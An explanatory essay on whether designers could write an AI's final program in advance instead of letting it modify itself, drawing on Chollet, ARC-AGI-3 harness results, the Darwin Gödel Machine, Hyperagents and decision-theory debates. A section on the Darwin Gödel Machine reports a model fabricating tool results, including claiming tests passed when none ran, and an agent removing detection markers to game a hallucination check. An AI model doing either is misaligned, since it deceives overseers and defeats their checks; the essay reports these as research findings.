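A situation can be new to a robot without being new to the people who built it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of generalization on this basis. *System-centric generalization* is a learning system's ability to handle situations it has not itself encountered. *Developer-aware generalization* is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

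When the robot with four planners and a switch starts work in one of the four warehouses, the building is new to it but not to the engineers, who had the floor plans. Its success there shows no developer-aware generalization, because the engineers did the work in advance. Finding its way through the plastic strips would count, provided the engineers had never come across any either. Chollet notes that the two definitions of generalization coincide if one treats the developer as part of the system.

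He also distinguishes degrees of generalization, which correspond fairly well to how much designers can write in advance.

| Degree | Chollet's example | A warehouse equivalent | What designers can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Noughts and crosses by exhaustive search | One building, with the floor plan | The finished planner |
| Local | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs | New boxes of a familiar kind | A system trained in advance on many examples |
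| Broad | Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen | Any warehouse, with whatever is in it | A procedure for working out how to behave there |
| Extreme | People handling tasks that no earlier humans met | Any job at all | A far more general procedure |

In the top row nothing is uncertain, so there is nothing to generalize to. Chollet says that a sorting algorithm proven correct doesn't "generalize" to new lists of numbers. The objection is strongest here. With local generalization, designers know what sort of photograph will come next, but not which one. Chollet calls these cases "known unknowns", and designers can often deal with them before release. The novelty reply is mainly about the bottom two rows, which involve "unknown unknowns".

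Chollet describes people doing what the objection recommends. In the 1960s Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in human intelligence tests. Because developers can see the tests, they can work out a general solution to the puzzles and write it into a program. Chollet complains that the developers are then solving the test themselves. That is a fair criticism of a test meant to measure the machine's intelligence, but it doesn't count against the program as a tool. Chollet accepts that performance on a specific task is the right measure when nobody wants anything beyond the task as first specified.

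He also quotes a choice that Friedberg put to programmers in 1958. To make a machine practise a profession, people must either reduce the profession to a science exact enough for them to tell the machine precisely what to do, or build a machine that can do things without precise instructions. The objection assumes that the first option is open whenever designers can predict the successor. It usually is for a robot in a known building, but for a robot that may end up in any warehouse, designers would need an exact science of everything that customers do to their buildings.

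### How likely a foreseen situation has to be

Even when some situations are unforeseeable, prewriting may still be the better choice if they are rare. Suppose a prewritten planner is worth 100 in a situation that the engineers foresaw and 20 in any other, where the robot mostly stops and waits for help. A robot that adapts is worth 90 in either case, less 5 for the extra computing and testing. If $p$ is the probability that the situation is one the engineers foresaw, prewriting is better when

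$$100p + 20(1 - p) > 90 - 5,$$

which means that $p$ must be above 0.8125. The engineers can get nearly one building in five wrong and still be right to prewrite the planner.

The values are invented, but they make it easy to see what the decision depends on. If the prewritten robot is worth $G$ in foreseen situations and $B$ in others, and the adaptive one is worth $A$ after costs, the threshold is

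$$p > \frac{A - B}{G - B}.$$

Suppose the prewritten robot drives on in an unforeseen situation instead of stopping, and damages stock, so that $B$ is −300 instead of 20. The threshold for $p$ then rises to 0.9625. A safe default such as stopping can therefore make prewriting the better choice over a much wider range of $p$. If $B$ is 20 but the adaptive robot learns slowly and is worth only 60 after costs, prewriting is better whenever $p$ is above one half.

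The engineers can also combine the two, with a prewritten planner for the situations they foresaw and a learning procedure for the rest. If the robot can reliably tell which kind of situation it is in, and including the learning procedure still lowers its value by 5, the combination is worth 95 in foreseen situations and 85 in others. That is better than the purely adaptive robot whenever $p$ is above zero, and better than the purely prewritten one unless $p$ is above about 0.93. But the robot at the cold store can't tell that its situation is unforeseen, because it detects only a wall and nothing unusual.

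Designers can also wait until an unforeseen situation occurs and then write a new planner themselves, so the robot doesn't have to modify itself. Suppose a prewritten robot has a 1% chance each day of meeting a lasting change that it can't handle, and the engineers need $k$ days to send a planner that can. The robot then works normally for 100 days out of every $100 + k$ on average. Ignoring the engineers' wages, this is better than the adaptive robot's 0.8125 if $k$ is less than about 23. But this approach works only if the situation lasts longer than the repair takes and the robot does no serious harm in the meantime.

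The hardest number to estimate is $p$, because the designers have to judge how often they will be surprised. They might estimate it from past customers. If the specification covered everything in the buildings of 48 of the last 60 customers, $p$ is about 0.80, just too low for prewriting. But the estimate is less reliable the less the next customer resembles those 60.

### When there is no time to learn

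The threshold assumes that learning always works, but a system may not have time to learn what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, used a game with two levers to work out when an agent does better with fixed behaviour.

One lever always pays 0. The other pays a random amount with an average of $\mu$, which stays the same for the agent's whole life but differs from one life to the next. Across lives, $\mu$ follows a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of $\sigma_p$, so the uncertain lever is usually the worse one. A second standard deviation, $\sigma_l$, sets how much the payments vary from pull to pull, and so how hard it is to estimate $\mu$. The agent has $T$ pulls in total. The best plan is to try the uncertain lever $n$ times and then keep to whichever lever looks better, with $n$ chosen to maximize

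$$-n + E\left[(T - n)\, \mu\, P(\hat{\mu} > 0)\right].$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the agent's estimate of $\mu$ after the trial period. The first term is the expected loss from the trials, which averages 1 per trial. The second is the agent's expected gain from the trials over the rest of its life.

If payments have no noise, a single pull of the uncertain lever reveals $\mu$. When $\sigma_p$ is 1, that lever is better in about 16% of lives, and trying it is worthwhile if the agent has more than about 13 pulls. When $\sigma_p$ is 0.5, it is better in only 2% of lives, and the agent needs about 237 pulls for the trial to be worthwhile. If payments are noisy, the agent needs even more pulls.

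Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between conditions where the agent should explore and conditions where it should never pull the uncertain lever. Fixed behaviour is best when lives differ little. It can also be best when lives differ a lot and adapting would be very valuable, if the agent can't learn fast enough to benefit. Learning is worthwhile in a wider range of conditions when lifetimes are longer.

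This matters for the argument from novelty because an unfamiliar situation isn't always a reason to adapt. A robot at a two-day trade fair should probably use its default planner, even if its engineers didn't expect a hall like that one. If the same robot is going to spend ten years in a warehouse, it should learn the building. But it should still stop at once when a pallet starts to fall, even if the pallet is unusual.

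Lange and Sprekeler also trained neural networks to play the game. During a life, a network's weights stayed fixed and only its internal activity changed, so each network was a fixed learner. Training produced networks that explored and then chose in some conditions, and networks that always took the safe lever in others, even in lives where the other lever was better. The boundary between the two kinds was roughly where the theory predicted.

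Close to the boundary, some of the 1,000 networks trained under the same conditions from different starting points never tried the uncertain lever, while the rest explored. So designers who knew the game, the lifetime and the training method could still have been wrong about whether a particular network would learn at all. Lange and Sprekeler also warn that a learning strategy suited to one lifetime may not suit another. Designers who write a fixed learner don't have to foresee what the system will find, but they still have to foresee how long it will have to learn.

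### Learning in a world that never changes

In all these cases the system learns because it lacks information about its environment. But learning can be useful even when the environment never changes and designers know its rules completely. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver compared *converging* algorithms, which settle on the best single solution, with *tracking* algorithms, which keep adjusting to recent experience, and found that tracking can be useful even in such an environment.

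In one of the experiments described in Koop's *Investigating Experience* (2008), an agent wandered at random among twenty positions, ten black and ten white, and sometimes looked at the colour. Before each look it had to predict the probability of seeing black. It couldn't tell where it was, and its memory was a single adjustable number.

The best single prediction is 50%, because half the world is black. Koop measured errors with a penalty that is close to 0 for confident correct predictions and very large for confident wrong ones. The converged agent's average penalty was 0.69. Black positions lie next to one another, so an agent that has just seen black will probably see it again. An agent that adjusted its number sharply after each look had a penalty of 0.10 when it looked on 80% of steps, 0.24 when it looked on half, and 0.45 when it looked on a fifth. Agents that adjusted too sharply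 did worse than the converged one.

A designer could foresee everything about this world except where the agent will be. She could write in a fixed prediction of 50%, and no other fixed prediction would do better. But she couldn't write in the colour around the agent at a particular moment, which the tracking agent holds in its memory.

Koop reports a similar result for Go on a 5×5 board. The converging program prepared for each game with 250,000 practice games against itself and then kept its evaluation of the board fixed. The tracking program started each game with no knowledge and played 10,000 practice games from the current position before every move. It won 62.5% of 200 games when both programs' evaluations used only single points, 80.5% when they also used patterns up to 2×2, and 86.5% with patterns up to 3×3. It also used less than half as much computing time.

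The converging program had learned that the centre is usually a good place to play. Koop describes a position where playing the centre loses and a normally poor corner move wins. The tracking program found the corner move because it was evaluating that particular game. On a board this small, Black can always win with perfect play, so in principle designers could work out a perfect player in advance. The converging program failed because it had too little memory to treat every position separately. Koop says tracking helps in both experiments because memory is limited.

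Knowledge written in advance was still useful. In later tests by Silver, a Go program that used only long-term knowledge won 5% of games against the weakest setting of GnuGo, an established program. One that learned only during the game won 18%, and one that did both won 32%. This is some evidence for combining a prewritten planner with a learning procedure, although none of these programs changed its code.

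Giving the agent more memory would work for small problems, but Javed and Sutton's *big world hypothesis* implies that it won't work in general, because the world is always bigger than the agent. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, note that researchers usually represent this idea by putting an explicit limit on the agent. The agent then does best to keep adapting, so that it makes good use of its limited capacity. But such limits can be arbitrary and difficult to build in, and may reduce the benefit of giving the agent more capacity. They therefore describe a setting in which the agent is part of the environment, which constrains it whatever its capacity.

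The warehouse roughly illustrates why a bigger computer might not be enough. Suppose fifty robots with identical computers share the building. No robot can store a complete model of the other forty-nine, and if the engineers double every robot's memory, they also double how much there is to model in each of the others. A robot can use a simplified model of the others, but the best simplification may depend on what they are doing that day.

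Limited memory gives a robot a different reason to adapt than the plastic strips do. The engineers could have listed the strips if they had thought of them, but no list would let a robot store more than its memory can hold. Adapting to limited memory also doesn't require the robot to rewrite its code, since every tracking agent in these experiments used a fixed learning algorithm.

### Fixed weights in unfamiliar games

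Experiments can partly show how well a fixed learner handles unfamiliar situations, and the evidence changed a good deal in 2026. In 2019 Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had broad generalization. He introduced the ARC puzzles to measure progress. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The AI has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

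The weights of the large language models that take this test, the parameters set in training, don't change between moves. The *harness*, the software connecting the model to the game, carries text and other state from one move to the next, and only that text and state change. So the model and its harness together make a fixed learner.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports the model's scores on games outside the public set. Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. Its best was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. These two scores came from different reasoning settings, but the gap between harnesses is at least 35 points at every setting.

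| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter harness at its maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline was the median number of actions among people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to remain a difference between people and AI.

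Tests of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, show the effect of stored state even more directly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the model performed on the benchmark's public games. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, and scored 13.3%. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the same model scored 38.3%.

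Scores from different harnesses can't be used to compare models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself published, between Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. The gap between Astra's two scores is still relevant to the objection, because it measures how much a system with fixed weights gains from better use of what it has already seen.

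These results strongly support the objector's answer. A system can master unfamiliar games without any change to its weights, so unfamiliarity alone is a poor reason to think an AI must rewrite itself. But the results don't support the original objection, because Astra worked out its strategy for each game as it played, without OpenAI's developers having predicted it and written it in.

The games are also only partly unfamiliar. Developers know in advance that each one will be a turn-based puzzle, and they can play 25 demonstration games. ARC Prize says the games have deterministic, closed-ended rules and goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. It doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. In a warehouse, the robot may also have to notice that the job no longer matches its engineers' description.

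In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, and Astra did more than keep notes. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. This is self-programming by Thórisson and colleagues' definition, at least at the first level, because Astra composed new programs at runtime from actions it already had. Whether it is also self-modification depends on whether "the system" includes the files Astra writes or only its weights. Astra's developers might well have predicted that it would write a search program for a maze, but they could not have written the patrol program without first finding out how the patrols moved.

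## What self-rewriting programs show about predictability

Astra wrote its patrol program during a game, for use in that game. Researchers have also built agents that rewrite the code they run on and pass the rewritten code to later versions. These experiments are relevant to the objection's claims about whether designers could have written the final program at the start and whether that program still works once it stops modifying itself.

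### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a large language model and a Python program around it. The model's weights never change, so all the self-modification happens in the program. At the start, the program gives the model only two tools, one that runs commands and one that shows or overwrites whole files.

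Each iteration has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of working agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

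The choice of parent is partly random. If agent $i$ solves a fraction $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and has $n_i$ working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}.$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to pick it. Even an agent that solves only 20% gets 0.05 if it has no children.

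Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 iterations on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The initial agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

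They also ran versions with parts of the method removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The initial agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The second row partly supports the objection. In that version the agent that writes the changes never improves, yet it still produced 19 of the 30 percentage points gained on SWE-bench. A fixed program that writes other programs can therefore produce much of the improvement. But it still has to search for those programs, and it could not have identified the best one at the start.

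Some things about the search were predictable, such as the final score. In three runs on Polyglot, the best agents averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Someone who had seen those runs could roughly forecast the best agent's score in the next one, but couldn't write the agent from that forecast.

The effect of a single change was much harder to foresee. On SWE-bench, o1 proposed each change as an improvement and a working coding agent implemented it, but only 51.3% of the resulting agents could still do basic code editing.

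### Whether engineers could have written the final agent

Six changes led from the initial agent to the best one on SWE-bench:

1. It checks that a solution alters something besides test files, and tries again if it doesn't.
2. It can view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file.
3. It can replace one piece of text, provided that the text occurs exactly once.
4. It summarizes a conversation that has become too long for the model.
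5. It produces several solutions, tests them and keeps the best.
6. Before each new attempt, it shows the model the earlier attempts and their test results.

Any competent engineer could have written these changes. The designers had clearly thought of the second before the run began, because they noted in the initial file tool's description that it can't show part of a file, and explained in the command tool's description how to print lines 10 to 25. They kept the initial agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. Zhang and colleagues also list memory and self-reflection among the components that people already build into agents by hand, and the fourth and sixth changes closely resemble these.

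Other people had already written an agent about as good as the one the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved. OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1, an open-source agent designed by hand, used the same language model and solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. The best closed-source agents did better than the evolved agent on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, the evolved agent did far better than Aider, whose developers had been improving it for over a year.

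Self-modification was not necessary to reach 50% on SWE-bench, but OpenHands' developers didn't reach that score by predicting what the Darwin Gödel Machine would turn itself into.

Predicting the list of six changes would not have been enough either, because the same idea can work well or badly depending on how it is coded. Two agents in the archive both tried to make file editing more precise. One kept the old editing command and added options for changing particular lines or words, and it scored 23.3%. The other swapped the old command for the find-and-replace command from the list above, and it scored 40.5%. A designer who had correctly predicted that an agent would edit files more precisely could have written either version. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the second agent's parent could already view part of a file and the first agent's parent could not.

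Which version works better depends on how a particular language model reacts to a particular tool. Zhang and colleagues argue that this reaction depends heavily on the model's training and on the task, so engineers mostly have to test the versions. Suppose they had known all six changes in advance but could think of two ways to write each, giving 64 possible agents. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing them all would cost about $22,400, slightly more than the whole search. If the changes don't affect one another, the engineers can compare the two versions of each separately, which takes twelve tests and costs about $4,200. Knowing the changes in advance would then have saved most of the money, but the engineers would still have needed the tests.

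### Using the finished agent without further changes

After the search ended, Zhang and colleagues ran the best agent from each benchmark with other language models. The agents' code did not change during these tests.

| Benchmark | Language model | Initial agent | Finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
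| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the finished agent was clearly better than the initial one with every model tested, and it did best with a model that wasn't used in the search. Anyone can copy and use this agent, and the copy doesn't need the ability to rewrite itself.

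On Polyglot, the advantage almost disappeared with the two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but a gain of little more than one percentage point is weak evidence. The initial agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the finished agent with o3-mini. The changes seem to have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

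The agents' improvements also transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, close to the 30.7% solved by the agent evolved on Polyglot. But the agent evolved on Polyglot solved only 24.5% of SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. In another test, an agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other programming languages as one evolved on all of them.

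A frozen agent can therefore be very useful, particularly on tasks like those that shaped it. But designers could not have released it two weeks earlier, because they had to run the search to get its code. Similarly, the warehouse engineers could get a planner by running one robot in the laboratory.

### Which agents have good descendants

The last row of the table of removed parts shows that when the highest-scoring agent was always the parent, the search ended at 39.7% on SWE-bench instead of 50.0%. Designers would get roughly this result if they predicted a long line of modifications one step at a time, choosing the version they expected to score highest at each step. The search used real scores, though, not predictions of them.

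One reason is that two ancestors of the run's best agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. A rule that modified only the highest-scoring agent so far would probably have abandoned that lineage.

A score can mislead in at least two ways. It measures how well an agent solves its tasks, but the quality of the agent's descendants depends on how well the agent can be changed and how well it makes changes. The score is also noisy. On a sample of 60 tasks, chance typically moves the score of an agent that solves 40% of such tasks by about six points, so the top-scoring agent may just have been lucky.

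The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang, Piekos and colleagues introduced in 2025, judges an agent by its descendants instead. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes its measure, *clade-level metaproductivity*, which pools the results of all the agents descended from a given one. (A clade, in biology, is an ancestor with all its descendants.)

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks, and its three children solve 12 each. Agent B solves 24, and its three children solve 33 each. A is better when the agents are judged by their own scores (50% against 40%), but B is much better when they are judged by their descendants' scores (55% against 20%).

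The system uses the successes and failures in each clade to form a probability distribution for that clade's success rate. It then draws one value at random from each distribution and expands the agent with the highest draw. A clade with little data has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high draw and gets another chance. Always picking the agent with the best record could pass over agents with few descendants before they had a fair trial.

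Wang, Piekos and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by building some of them. Designers who wanted to predict the whole line in advance would have to estimate it without doing that. Even if they correctly forecast the next version and its score, they still wouldn't know whether the final version would descend from it.

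### Rewriting the part that proposes changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the designers wrote the instructions o1 follows to look for improvements, and no agent can alter them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) removes this restriction. A *hyperagent* is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which changes the program, including its own code. A hyperagent can therefore change the way it produces programs, which puts it at the third of Thórisson and colleagues' levels and should make it especially hard to predict.

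The researchers still held fixed the language models, the tasks, the scoring method and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. They ran each version five times and reported the median. On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had designed them specifically for coding. Their score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%.

The other tasks were further from programming. In one, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In another, it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's behaviour while the robot learns. During the search, the agent wrote reward functions for walking forward, and in the final test it had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives the scores on these final tests. On the paper task, a score of 1 would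 mean perfect agreement with the conference.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customized by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution designed by hand | 0.630 | 0.348 |

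The zeros for paper review exaggerate the difference. The initial agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning how to submit an answer.

The researchers customized the Darwin Gödel Machine by rewriting its instructions to suit tasks they knew were coming. Hyperagents had higher medians than this customized version on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. With five runs each, this doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, but it does suggest that designers who know the tasks can write much of what a hyperagent would otherwise have to discover about improving itself.

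A further test showed that knowing the tasks was essential. Zhang and colleagues gave hyperagents from the first two tasks a third task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level math problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations.

The hyperagents scored 0.0 at grading when first transferred, but after 50 iterations their best task agents scored 0.630. Runs that started from the initial hyperagent or from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine's agents scored 0.0. Most of the benefit came from the meta agent, which makes the changes. Transferring it alone gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for the task agent alone.

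The researchers had frozen a procedure for producing programs. It was worth copying, but it could not grade anything until it had written a new task agent. The coding agent evolved on SWE-bench, by contrast, was immediately useful on Polyglot. How much further modification a finished system needs therefore depends partly on how different the new task is from the old ones.

The transferred meta agents had acquired features such as a record of each version's scores and a written memory of what had worked, both of which engineers could have supplied. The initial hyperagent also largely caught up over a longer run. After 200 iterations on grading, it reached 0.610, compared with 0.640 for the transferred agents, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

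Entries in one such memory show how poorly a hyperagent predicted the effects of its own changes. Version 55 predicted 63% of the conference's decisions correctly but rejected too many papers. Version 64 predicted 61% correctly and was better balanced, and the hyperagent noted that it needed to combine the two versions' strengths. But version 66 was only 52% accurate and accepted 94% of papers. The hyperagent recorded this as an overcorrection and set a new accuracy target of 62–64%. To predict the next version, the hyperagent's designers would have had to foresee both the overcorrection and its response to it.

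Designers can also start the search with what they already know. In one run, Zhang and colleagues started with ProofAutoGrader, a hand-designed grader, and a transferred meta agent. Accuracy on the full set of grading problems rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The improved grader depended on both the people who wrote the original and the search that changed it.

### Evolving an optimizer

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, September 2026) uses language models to design optimizers, programs that look for the input that gives a function its lowest value. Unlike a coding agent, a finished optimizer doesn't call a language model. It includes a small neural network that adjusts its search as it runs.

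A task agent edits the optimizer's code, and a hyper agent edits the prompts that direct both agents. The system therefore modifies itself through the prompts, and the modified agents produce the optimizer. A tree stores earlier versions so that the search can return to them.

The score is the fraction of the distance from the starting value to the lowest possible value that the optimizer covers. If a function starts at 100, its minimum is 0 and the optimizer gets down to 3, the score is 0.97. Among the versions that Yu and colleagues examine, these steps stand out:

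| Step | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.877 | A simple optimizer with two adjustable settings |
| 4 | 0.920 | The task agent replaced it with one resembling SHADE |
| 9 | 0.877 | The task agent undid unsuccessful changes |
| 24 | 0.918 | It tried a new direction |
| 63 | 0.971 | It added local search and gave the network information about progress |

Researchers published the SHADE optimizer in 2013, so the first large gain came from rediscovering a known design. Local search is also an old idea. An expert could have suggested either at the start, but would have found it much harder to predict which combination would reach 0.971, or that it would do so 59 steps after the first success.

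After further training, the final optimizer averaged 0.967 on sixteen test functions, while the best existing optimizer in the comparison averaged 0.894. Yu and colleagues call this an improvement of 121.7%, but they calculate that figure from how far each score exceeds the score of the worst optimizer in the comparison. The final optimizer's average is about 8% higher than that of the best existing one.

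The network had not trained on the test functions, but the search used test scores to choose between candidates, so the final score may overstate how good the optimizer is. Better evidence comes from running the finished optimizer, without retraining, in three other settings of the benchmark and on planning routes for drones. Yu and colleagues conclude from these tests that it doesn't easily overfit. For problems with constraints or several objectives, they ran the search again, starting from the finished optimizer.

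### When there is no finished version to freeze

Unlike these systems, Live-SWE-agent, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't separate the search from the use of its result. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it changes its own tools while working on a software problem. One problem might lead it to write a tool for searching log files, and another a tool for comparing two versions of a file.

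Designers could save the tools an agent writes for one problem and supply them for the next. The agent may soon have little left to write if the problems are similar, but if each problem calls for a different tool, the saved tools are only a better starting point and the agent still needs to be able to extend them.

A person can also read the changes in these experiments, because the agents edit Python code and prompts while the language models keep their original weights. An engineer can read six changes to a program, judge each one and write it into another agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that later systems could rewrite their own training scripts and so produce new models. The engineer could copy such a model just as easily, but she could not extract a list of improvements from billions of altered parameters, and she would have been even less able to write the changes in advance.

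### Finding the highest score is not always finding the best agent

Each of these searches needs an automatic score, because examining every version by hand would be too slow. Even for paper review, where experts disagree, the researchers scored the agents against past conference decisions. Designers have to know how to measure success before the search starts, and a version with a high score may not be what they wanted.

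In a smaller experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result without running anything. In one case, it wrote that six tests had passed when none had run. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this fault. Their program inserted special markers whenever the model actually used a tool, and detected invented results by looking for copies of those markers in the model's own text. They told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code.

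One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from the record, so the check could no longer find any copies, but the model could still invent results. Another agent scored 1.67 by making the model invent fewer results. A designer who froze the highest-scoring successor would have kept the wrong one. The researchers could tell the two apart only because they read what each had changed.

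## Foresight about goals and unsolved questions

Zhang and colleagues could reject the agent that had removed the markers because they knew what they wanted. But designers may be unsure what an AI should aim at, or which answer to an open philosophical question it should act on. They could then predict the successor perfectly and still not know whether to write it.

### Why the AI can't simply fix its own decision theory

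The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, imagined a *seed AI*, an initial system that would improve itself until it was far more intelligent than people. The institute expected many, perhaps all, of the seed AI's components to be flawed at first, and expected the AI to find the flaws and replace the components. But it treated decision theory as a problem people had to solve beforehand. In a forum discussion, Eli Tyre asked why. Researchers had noticed that some decision theories let others exploit an agent or keep it from cooperating, so a seed AI could presumably notice this too and switch to a better theory.

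This turns the objection around, because Tyre was asking why designers who have self-modification need so much foresight.

Part of the answer is that an AI may use its current decision theory to judge a new one. This does no harm with a route planner, because the slow planner and the engineers count the same routes as short. But a CDT agent judges decision theories by their causal consequences, so it would choose Son-of-CDT and keep its cut-off. One participant compared this to a utility function that omits something the designers wanted, which the AI won't necessarily add as it becomes more capable.

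The AI might also reason about decision theory without using its present theory to choose among theories. People seem able to do this. A philosopher who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem can read an argument for taking one and change her mind because she finds it convincing, without calculating that the change would benefit her. Whether an AI could do the same depends on whether designers know how to write a program that responds to good arguments.

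Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thinks decision theory is worth studying even if no one installs a decision theory in an AI. CDT and evidential decision theory recommend such strange behaviour in some cases that he suspects people misunderstand something basic about how decisions work, and he hopes that clearing this up would help researchers understand optimization in general. He doesn't mind if an AI's correct reasoning arises by accident, provided the AI turns out safe and reliable. On this view, researchers would still need to understand decision theory even if self-modification meant they didn't have to write a decision theory into the AI.

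### Yudkowsky's case against leaving philosophy to a program

In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that he had repeatedly been sceptical of proposals to have an AI answer philosophical questions that its designers couldn't answer themselves. He didn't think this was impossible in principle, only very unreliable. His argument was roughly:

1. Philosophical problems are not well-specified problems that merely need more computation than one person can do.
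2. They are problems because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer.
3. If people had the procedure, they could probably work out the answer themselves with relatively little computing power.

Designers who have no idea how to solve a philosophical problem can't credibly claim to know that their program will solve it. As an example, one writer asked readers to imagine someone announcing a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of processor time.

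Designers often rely on programs to find answers they don't know themselves. A programmer who doesn't know which two primes multiply to 8,051 can write a program that tries each possible divisor, and she can check its answer, 83 × 97, by multiplying. She can do this because she knows what would count as an answer. People disagree about whether free will exists and about what would count as an answer to that question, so a designer would not know what to tell a program to look for or how to check what it found.

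The objection is that if designers know the result, they can write it. Yudkowsky argues roughly the reverse, that if designers can write a trustworthy program, they can get the result. If he is right, designers can't avoid an unsolved question by building an initial system and copying whatever it turns into, because they would have no more reason to trust the copied answer than the program that produced it.

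His third step is the easiest to doubt, because designers might have a reliable procedure that would take people far too long to carry out, like the idealized chess player's.

### Dai's case for letting the AI do it

Wei Dai takes the opposite view. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he suggests that philosophy may be a fully general but very slow way to solve problems. People use it on questions they have no other method for, and sometimes it gives them a faster method for a whole class of questions, as the philosophy of science did for science. In metaphilosophy, people study philosophy itself in the same way, to understand what they are doing when they do it and how they could do it better.

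Dai compares philosophy to Schmidhuber's General Turing Machine, which can edit what it has already written. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops editing and its last answer is correct, even if it never signals that it has finished.

For example, suppose the problem is whether a program $M$ ever halts. The machine writes "no", runs $M$ one step at a time, and changes the answer to "yes" if $M$ halts. It makes at most one edit, and its final answer is right for every program. But if it still shows "no" after a billion steps, nobody can tell whether that answer is final. If philosophy is like this, Yudkowsky's third step fails, because people could have a procedure that leads to the right answer without being able to finish it or know when they had finished.

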